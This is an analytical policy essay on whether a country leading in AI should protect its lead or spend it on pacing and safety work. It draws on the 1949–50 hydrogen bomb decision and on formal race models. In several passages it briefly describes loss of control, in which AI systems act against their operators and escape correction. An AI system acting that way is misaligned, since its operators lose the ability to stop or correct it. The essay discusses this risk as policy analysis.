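# Keeping a lead in AI or using it for caution: two aims for government policy

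## What a technological lead is, and two things a government can do with it

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to develop their most capable systems more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed. President Donald Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

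The exchange reflects a choice that any government faces when its companies are ahead in a powerful technology. The government can try to stay as far ahead as possible, or it can give up some of the lead to allow time to make the technology safer. How much it can give up depends on what being ahead means, which people define in several ways.

A lead is how far one country's AI is ahead of a rival's. People usually measure it in months of progress on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two ways of counting those months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current performance. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current performance. Most published estimates are of the backward-looking gap,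 because estimating the forward-looking gap requires forecasting the follower's chips, talent and speed.

Even the backward-looking number is rough. Companies launch models every few weeks or months, so the measured gap jumps on launch days even though the underlying research hasn't changed. Launch dates also miss models that companies are using only internally. According to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk, this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for a while and Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

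### Four kinds of lead

A country can lead in compute as well as in models. Compute is the computing power, supplied mainly by advanced chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A country with more of it can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users. *The Myth of the AI Race*, a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, placed the main American advantage in compute. It judged the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal in January 2026 for everyday work such as summarising documents or writing routine code.

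A country can also lead in how widely its economy uses AI. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes Washington as betting that the most capable models will turn into strategic advantage, and Beijing as betting on wide adoption, with cheap "good enough" models and AI in factories and machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes part of China's approach to American limits on chip sales, which leave Chinese companies short of compute and push them towards efficiency. If China's bet is right, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters less than Washington assumes, and the United States would lose less by giving some of it up.

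In military use, Kyle Dotterrer, an army researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that the ideas behind AI spread too quickly for any armed force to keep a lead in them, and that the advantage goes to whoever fields working systems fastest. Ukraine is the clearest case. It has no frontier models, yet CEPA's *Who is winning the AI race* describes it as the world's fastest adopter of battlefield AI, with drones that steer themselves through Russian jamming and hit their targets up to 80% of the time, compared with as little as 20% before.

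A country can have one of these leads without the others. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) proposes a sensible test for any claim that a country "leads in AI", which is whether the advantage changes what one side can do to the other. By that test, China would have a serious lead if it could attack American infrastructure with AI and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, but not if it only ranked one place higher on a general leaderboard.

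### Why months and compute can move apart

A country can add chips faster than its rival and still have its lead, measured in months, shrink. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers part of the explanation. It models the performance *p* that a developer gets from investing *i* dollars in compute as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *f* combines how much computing a dollar buys with how much performance that computing yields. Both improve every year, so any given level of performance gets cheaper, which the paper calls the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any given budget also yields more performance, which the paper calls the performance effect. Followers can therefore reach last year's frontier cheaply while the biggest spenders move on to a new one. If performance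 hits a ceiling, though, the leader cannot improve further and the followers narrow the gap.

Followers can also progress more cheaply by staying close behind the leader and using what it has shown to work. This is called fast-following. ChinaTalk calls it "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding in another's slipstream. One form is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Sometimes a follower only needs to know that a method works. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it did not say how it had trained the model. But *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the release showed the approach worked at scale, which had been the main question. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning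 model.

ChinaTalk describes how the think tank IFP puts these pieces together: it works out how many months of lead the difference in compute should produce, then subtracts what distillation takes back. Each step up in capability needs a multiple of the compute of the last one, so the months grow only with the logarithm of the advantage. As a rough formula,

lead in months = 12 × (log *R* ÷ log *g*) − *d*

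where *R* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, *g* is the factor by which the leader's effective compute (chips plus gains in efficiency) grows each year, and *d* is the number of months the follower recovers by fast-following.

A leader's compute advantage can grow while its lead in time shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has 4 times the follower's compute, effective compute grows fourfold a year, and fast-following shortens the lead by 3 months. The compute advantage alone gives a lead of 12 months, which fast-following cuts to 9. If the advantage then doubles to 8 times but growth speeds up to sixteenfold a year, compute alone gives only 9 months, and the lead falls to 6.

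In that example, the follower is further behind in effective compute, because nine months at the old speed were worth one and a half doublings and six months at the new speed are worth two. This matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up progress by doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. When that happens, the lead in months can shrink while the gap between the two countries' models grows.

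Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that denying China compute can preserve a lead, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while Washington was tightening its export controls (limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad). A shrinking gap in months is weak evidence for this view. Faster progress or better distillation would also shrink the gap, and it might have narrowed further without the controls.

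Compute is still probably the more durable of the two leads. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades. Their examples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on factories and manufacturing know-how that a rival cannot download. Dotterrer makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have ever built even though the physics has been in textbooks for generations. But he thinks AI chips are much harder to deny to a rival than enriched uranium, because companies sell them around the world.

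### The lead as a goal and the lead as time

A government with a lead in AI still has to decide how to use it. One strategy treats the lead as the goal. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan takes this view, with "dominance in this global race" as its primary aim. A government that thinks this way may still want safe AI, but it will resist any safety measure that reduces its lead.

The other strategy is to give up lead time for safety work, by slowing down on purpose and accepting that the rival gets closer. It depends on the margin for caution, which is the time a leader can give up this way without being overtaken. The usual proposal is pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the example of a cap on the compute that companies put into research while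 they go on selling and deploying the models they have. Holding back a finished model for extra tests is not pacing, as ChinaTalk notes, because the company's abilities keep growing internally.

If the rival's speed does not change, a leader that runs at half speed for a year loses six months of its lead, the same as if it had stopped completely for six months. It may lose less if the rival depends on fast-following, because the rival then has less to follow and may slow as well. Even so, a prudent government would not plan to use up its whole lead, because it knows the size of the lead only roughly and would need some warning to speed up again if the rival came closer than expected.

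The leader could also use the same months to build defences against dangerous AI abilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems. Pilz and colleagues expect such abilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to spread to others later. A leader that has let its rival catch up has less time to build defences between those two points.

Parrack suggests using compute instead. A leader with far more chips than its rival could match the rival's research effort with a fraction of them and put much of the rest into safety and security. If that works, a country only a few months ahead could still be quite cautious. The plan depends on the advantage in chips lasting, and on companies or their government moving chips to safety work.

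Supporters of the two strategies can vote for the same measure, so their votes don't always show which strategy they favor. Suppose a country is six months ahead, and two advisers both support tighter export controls that would extend its lead to ten months. The adviser who wants to stay ahead would keep all ten months. The other would slow development by six months to test and repair the models, leaving the country four months ahead.

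Amodei wants the United States to pace its frontier models and to widen its lead by tightening limits on chip sales to China, as Kumari explains in *AI slow down* (2026). His company, Anthropic, has also asked for tighter chip controls. Pacing and chip limits are consistent, since a larger lead leaves more time for caution. They are also convenient for Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors would have fewer chips. Chinese observers may see no difference between keeping a lead and using it for caution. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, quotes Chinese experts for whom "slow down" and "don't stop" are two versions of one policy, to contain China and preserve American dominance. State media have their own reasons to present it that way. Still, a rival can see the chip controls today and can only guess whether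 the leader will ever use the extra time for caution.

### Being overtaken and losing control

People who want to protect the lead fear being overtaken, and with it military weakness, lost markets and a world that runs on a rival's technology. People who want to use the lead for caution fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop or correct them. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend.

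Making AI safe and staying ahead of a rival compete for the same time, so guarding against one danger can make the other more likely. Testing a model, finding out why it misbehaved and retraining it take weeks or months, during which a rival may advance. A government determined not to be overtaken will want to shorten that work. It will also be tempted to let AI systems do more of the research, because that speeds up progress the most, but people then understand less of what they are building.

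The fears also overlap, because being overtaken by a less careful developer might itself lead to loss of control. Bauschard quotes Amodei's argument that Chinese projects, if they were ahead, would run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard replies that Amodei warns that AI systems may escape human control, but assumes that China's will stay under the state's control. This is a fair objection to the argument about military domination. It is a much weaker objection to the argument about carelessness, because a system that escaped its operators in China would endanger everybody. It remains an open question whether American companies, one of which Amodei runs, are more careful.

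Some measures reduce both dangers. Better security at AI companies makes it harder for a rival to steal a model, and Parrack argues that pacing would give companies time to put that security in place. He also thinks pacing might not slow development much overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. This example covers only one company in one year, and it is better evidence that accidents cause delays than that a slower pace would have prevented the accidents.

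Racing can also undermine the lead and the security it is meant to provide. Arbel and Tokson argue that each breakthrough by the leader shows competitors where to put their effort. They also warn of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Bauschard notes that a very large American lead might give Chinese leaders a reason to act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

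### Joint restraint

A third option does not require a lead. If two countries slow down by the same amount, the distance between them stays the same, so neither loses ground by being cautious. Either country can propose this, although the one that is behind may not like an agreement that keeps it in second place.

The difficulty is trust. In Kumari's account of his essay, Amodei holds that any agreement with China would need strong verification, or would have to be narrow enough that breaking it gave neither side an overwhelming military advantage. His options run from a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, through tests of models for acute risks and a global standards body, to a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He considers a broad limit on the overall pace of development much harder because the reward for cheating could be enormous. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race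 is More Complicated Than You Think*, would start smaller. They want the United States to compete hard with China while exchanging information with it about AI accidents and methods of control, much as Washington and Moscow set up safeguards during their nuclear rivalry. Neither country would have to slow down, and a breach would do the other side little harm.

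## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–1950

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly. The United States still had many more bombs and more ways to deliver them. Over the next five months its government debated, mostly in secret, whether to extend that lead by building the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, or to hold back and invite others to do the same. It chose to build the weapon. Historians now know enough about the Soviet programme to consider what the United States would have lost by holding back.

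The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, roughly when American scientists had expected it. At the end of the war, most of them had guessed that the Soviet Union would need four or five years. But Herbert York, a physicist who later ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that nearly everyone in Washington was shocked. They thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward and had counted on the American nuclear monopoly to make up for the larger Soviet armies.

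Most of the proposed responses to the Soviet test were to expand existing work, such as by producing more uranium and more bombs, but one was to build a new kind of bomb. The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had argued for years for a bomb in which a fission explosion would set off fusion, the joining of light atoms such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Scientists expected this bomb, which they called the Super, to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as those of 1945. After the Soviet test, Teller had allies in Washington, including Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme.

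The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. It asked them "whether the nation would use such a weapon if it could be built" and how its military value compared with that of fission bombs.

### The committee's answer

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) gave technical reasons first. The only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it, and it might take many tests. If a design did work, its power would have no limit, because adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make a bigger explosion. A bomb that an aircraft could carry would devastate hundreds of square miles. The members could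 not say whether it would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs.

The members of the General Advisory Committee gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. York takes this as evidence that they did not exaggerate the difficulties to win a moral argument. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and they recommended work on raising production of bomb material, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and research on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission explosion more efficient.

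All eight opposed an all-out effort on the Super, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. In the majority annex, Oppenheimer, the Harvard president James Conant and four others wrote that the country should commit unconditionally not to build the weapon. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped the American example would help limit war. In the minority annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to reject it on ethical grounds and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

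Both groups considered what would happen if the Soviet Union built the Super anyway. The majority thought an American programme would not deter the Soviets, and that if they used the weapon, retaliation with the existing stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective to the use of a super". Fermi and Rabi agreed that the stockpile was adequate for retaliation. They added that other countries could very probably detect a test, so a pledge not to build the weapon might work even without inspectors.

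The committee was in effect arguing that the United States already had enough bombs to deter an attack, and could safely let a rival have a bigger one. It judged Soviet speed less well. The majority thought it "by no means certain that the Russians will produce one within a decade", but they produced one in six years.

### The case for building it, and Truman's choice

David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, and most of the other commissioners agreed with the committee. But the commissioners also told President Harry Truman in a report that they could not finally settle the question themselves. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* reprints the report.

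Strauss, Teller and their allies argued that Soviet scientists would get the hydrogen bomb sooner or later. In York's summary, they thought giving it up would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. They saw no moral difference between the hydrogen bomb and any other weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces, considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

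Some supporters of the hydrogen bomb were reluctant. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey, who was "very unhappy" to conclude that the country should build the bomb but did "not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race". The blog adds that Truman had good reason to suspect that Stalin would not hold back. The committee replied that this would not matter much, but it was asking the president to accept a great deal on trust.

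On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". The work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman* (2023) summarises a letter to Lilienthal from the same day, in which Truman asked the commission to establish whether the weapon was technically feasible and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department. He had rejected both versions of the committee's advice, though he had not yet ordered a finished weapon.

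### The tests of 1952 to 1955

At that point nobody had a working design. According to a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which draws on the physicist Hans Bethe's history of the project, American scientists found within months that nearly all their important assumptions were wrong. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out an arrangement in which radiation from a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate mass of fusion fuel. This design made very large explosions possible.

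| Date | Country | Test | Type | Explosive power (in tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | Hydrogen bomb with liquid fuel, weighing over 50 tons | 10 million |
| November 1952 | United States | King | Fission only | 500,000 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | Fission with some fusion | About 400,000 |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | Hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, practical for aircraft | 15 million |
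| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | Hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, carried by a bomber | A few million |

*Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) shows that the Soviet Union did not test a design like the American Mike device until three years after the Americans. People often put the American lead at about ten months, counting from Mike to the Soviet Joe 4 test, but Joe 4 was a large boosted fission bomb.

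### York's two alternative histories

In the 1975 article and then in a book, *The Advisors*, York considered what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In both of his alternative histories, the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and goes ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The United States works hard on boosted bombs and large fission bombs, as the committee had wanted, and so has the King bomb by November 1952 or earlier.

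When Joe 4 exploded in August 1953, the Americans would have immediately detected that it was partly a fusion bomb. It was no more powerful than King, so the Soviet Union would have caught up without getting ahead, but the shock would have led the United States to start a crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one took after Truman's decision, the first American hydrogen bomb would have exploded in April 1956. York thinks it would probably have come sooner, perhaps in September 1955, because the designers would have had better computers and the results of the booster tests.

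The Soviet Union gets its own hydrogen bomb on the real date in the "worst plausible" history, but not until 1957 or 1958 in the "most probable" one, because Soviet scientists have not learned from Mike that a much better design exists and have no fallout from it to analyse. York's dates imply the following gaps.

| History | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb | American position |
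|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years ahead |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | Between 9 months and just over 3 years ahead |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | Between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |

In the worst case, the United States would have given up a three-year lead and ended up roughly level with the Soviet Union. York thinks a few months either way would not have mattered, because a country typically needs several years to get from a first test to a large number of usable weapons, and the United States could produce them faster. The United States also had about 3,000 fission weapons in 1955, while the Soviet Union had about 200.

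York also describes a happier outcome. Without the American programme, the two sides might not have found the key idea until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. York thinks the chance of this was much less than even, but that it was worth a small risk.

### How well York's argument holds up

Soviet testimony counts heavily against the hope of an agreement. *Sakharov's H-bomb* reports that Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas were the basis of the Soviet hydrogen bombs and who later became a dissident, dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal. He wrote in his memoirs that Moscow would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness, and would have pressed on either way. *Sakharov in His Own Words*, Eisenhower and Sagdeev's review of the memoirs, notes that he felt closer to Teller than to Oppenheimer, which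 embarrassed many of his admirers.

The dates support him. *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, a history by the American Institute of Physics, dates the start of Sakharov's work on a hydrogen bomb with his teacher Igor Tamm to 1948, well before Truman's decision. The Federation of American Scientists took a different view in 1994, writing that the Soviet Union built its bomb after hearing of Teller's project. That view has some merit, since Soviet spies had passed on early American ideas. But if American research set off the Soviet programme, it did so long before January 1950, and a promise to stop then would have come too late to prevent it.

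None of this weakens York's estimate of the risk much, because he assumes from the start that the Soviet Union carries on. It mostly makes the happier outcome, which he already thought unlikely, even less likely.

His most probable history is easier to doubt, because it depends on Mike having helped Soviet scientists. The spy Klaus Fuchs could not have given them the right design. Bethe thought a programme based on what Fuchs knew would have failed, as the American one did at first. The Soviet scientists may have found the answer on their own, from another spy or from Mike's fallout, although they later said they had bungled the fallout analysis. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* treats the question as unsolved. Mike at least showed them that such a bomb was possible, as OpenAI's o1 later did for reasoning models. If they didn't need that hint, the worst plausible history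 is the better guide.

That history may be too favourable to the United States, since in it American designers find Teller and Ulam's idea on time. In reality the two men found it during calculations for a fusion experiment that the government had ordered in response to the first Soviet bomb, and Bethe described the events behind it as "accidental". Without the 1950 programme, American designers might have found the idea later. If they had found it a year later than York assumes, the United States would have tested its hydrogen bomb up to 17 months after the Soviet Union.

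The country's safety would then have depended on whether the committee was right about the stockpile. Actual events, with the roles reversed, suggest that it was. For three years only the United States had tested a true hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had far fewer atomic bombs, yet the United States neither attacked it nor forced it to give way. The United States had about fifteen times as many bombs, so it would have been safer in second place than the Soviet Union was. Soviet leaders might have been bolder than Eisenhower, but York is probably right about military security. He says less about how allies and American voters would have reacted to a hydrogen bomb that only the Soviet Union had.

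It is also doubtful that American restraint would have lasted. In 1954 testimony quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer accepted that the majority annex had opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort. But he said the committee had told the commission that this could not be "unqualified and permanent opposition". He also testified that the report would have had a different tone if the committee's members had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951. They had recommended restraint when the available design looked poor, and restraint became much harder to defend once there was a good one.

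### What carries over to AI

The hydrogen bomb decision is closer to the present dispute over AI than the wartime atomic bomb project is, because the United States was already ahead and some of its leading experts asked it to hold back. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often have the wartime project in mind, and some want a government AI project modelled on it. In September 2026 Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, compared the quarrel over Amodei's proposal to "Oppenheimer vs Truman", with a fearful industry opposing fearless governments. The comparison is loose, because Oppenheimer wanted the United States never to build the hydrogen bomb, while Amodei is asking only for pacing.

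The committee's way of judging a lead is still useful. It asked how badly off the country would be if its rival got the weapon first, and its answer relied on the atomic stockpile. A government that wants to slow AI down needs a similar answer, such as defences that would hold against a rival's best AI-run cyberattacks. York's point about Mike also applies to AI, because it describes a form of fast-following.

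York's reassurance about small gaps is harder to apply to AI. A gap of a few months hardly mattered in the 1950s because it took years to turn a tested bomb into an arsenal. A company can run a new AI model on thousands of chips soon after training it, and if the model speeds up research, a small gap could grow. Armies and industries are slower to put models to use, which leaves some time to catch up. Cheating would also be easier to hide, because training a model produces nothing as obvious as the distant explosions that Fermi and Rabi could count on instruments to detect.

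The biggest difference is the source of the danger. The committee most feared that somebody would choose to drop hydrogen bombs on cities, which the threat of retaliation could discourage. Tests of the bombs also killed people, including a soldier and a small child near the Soviet test of 1955. If the warnings about loss of control are right, an AI system could become dangerous while its developers are still building or testing it. This could happen without anyone deciding to do harm, in which case the threat of retaliation would not prevent it.

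A country leading in AI therefore has more to gain from holding back alone than the United States had in 1950. If the Soviet Union had ignored American restraint, the United States would have gained little, because the weapon it feared was the Soviet one. A country that slows its own AI development makes its companies less likely to lose control of a system, and it can use the time to make their systems safer. It would still be exposed to a rival's mistakes, so the benefit depends partly on who would otherwise build a dangerous system first. If the danger grows with capability, the leader would most likely be the first to build one.

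## Formal models of a race between developers

York could estimate the disadvantage of holding back because the bomb tests had already happened and he knew their dates. Nobody has such dates for AI, so economists and political scientists have instead modeled simplified races, in which each competitor trades speed against safety, and worked out what a rational competitor would do. Most of the numbers in these models are illustrative, but the models are still useful for identifying what must be true for a lead to give anyone room for caution.

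### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins every team.

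A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the share of the value that a team loses when somebody else wins. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second-placed team by a gap Δ. How safe the leader can be depends on what would tempt the second-placed team.

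1. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, because it starts Δ behind.
2. A follower that does this gets at most *s* − Δ, which is the chance that its own, less safe AI avoids disaster.
3. A follower that accepts second place gets (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. It accepts second place as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.
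5. The leader gets more from a safer win, so it chooses the highest level that does not tempt the follower. That level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the intermediate steps. This result is the most the leader can hope for. A follower that dropped all its precautions, even though it would still lose, would force the leader to lower its safety level to Δ.

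Suppose the gap is 0.2. If enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 and still be sure of winning, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it can choose 0.4. The follower would then have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth about 0.2 to it. Losing is worth half the leader's safety level, also 0.2, so the follower has no reason to try. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

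A wider gap and lower enmity are therefore substitutes. Doubling the gap or halving enmity doubles the safety level that the leader can maintain. A measure that widens the gap achieves less if it also makes rivals more hostile. If a government's export controls widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader could maintain the same safety level as before.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the steps above use only the follower's. The follower's dread of the leader's victory limits how cautious the leader can be, and the leader can reduce that dread. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. If each team pledged half the prize to causes it valued as much as winning, enmity would in effect halve. With a gap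 of 0.2 and an initial enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Pledges to less attractive causes would help less. The follower would also have to believe the promise, which is difficult if the winner might become powerful enough to ignore the courts.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the chance of disaster before anyone knows who will lead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

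| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. A team that knows every team's capability cuts corners when a rival is close behind, which happens more often. However, if enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer when teams know every team's capability than when they know only their own.

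Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins.

The gap in the formula is between the first team and the second, whatever their nationality. Suppose the best American company is 0.2 ahead of the best Chinese one but only 0.02 ahead of another American company, and enmity between all of them is 0.5. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.04, compared with 0.4 if the other American company did not exist. American companies presumably fear each other less than they fear a Chinese victory, but their enmity would have to be a tenth as high to restore the safety level to 0.4. A national lead gives a company little room for caution unless its government,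 or an agreement with its domestic rivals, stops them from racing each other.

The warning about information depends on the assumption that the slightest advantage decides the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model states racing to build a dangerous military technology, where a larger lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads greatly raise the chance of winning. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is wide, but drastically reduce safety if it is narrow. On balance, public information about capabilities is less risky than private information, except when small leads are very decisive.

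### Whether the follower holds back

A leader's caution achieves little if the follower uses a dangerous technology anyway. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. In the model, if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A lead then protects the leader from its rival's recklessness, and a leader that slowed down enough to let its rival catch up would lose that protection. A government cannot count on the same restraint from a capable follower in a very hostile race.

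In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Sometimes each side gains enough that the bargain needs no outside enforcement. But when being first brings large rewards, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them falls within a middle range. A plausible reason is that a leader far ahead has little need to bargain, while a follower close behind still hopes to win.

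### When rivals can slow down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their development speed at any time and react to each other. Speeds range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what that knowledge covers. Beyond that point, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the firm goes further. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

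Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would lower the value of racing as much as the actual danger does. The firms' behaviour depends on how high this rate is.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
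| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, because racing at every point is no longer stable |

The lower limit is the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing together. The upper limit is what a firm gives up by pacing while its rival keeps racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances faster, at *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

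In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If the leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing, the leader earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start.

The leader also loses its lead by pacing in this model. It slows or stops, the follower races until it has caught up, and then both pace. If safety knowledge is far behind, the leader does not wait, because it would lose growth while its existing systems remained dangerous. This is discouraging for a government that wants to pace and stay ahead. But the two firms in the model have the same top speed, whereas Parrack's proposal relies on the leader having far more chips.

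Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay *L*, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. Pacing fails whatever the delay when the danger is low, and survives any delay when the danger is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only if the delay is short.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the size of the temptation to race secretly. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, each firm earns 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. A firm that races against a rival that never finds out earns 0.42. Secret racing becomes worthwhile once the delay before the rival finds out exceeds about 0.6 of the time that a racing firm needs to raise its capability by one unit. Companies' internal use of unreleased models already creates some delay. Fudenberg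 and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal research could shorten it.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but here it makes restraint easier. The results differ because the teams in their model cannot respond to what they learn after choosing. When competitors can respond, knowing how capable a rival has become also lets them detect when that rival breaks an agreement.

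### Why companies race

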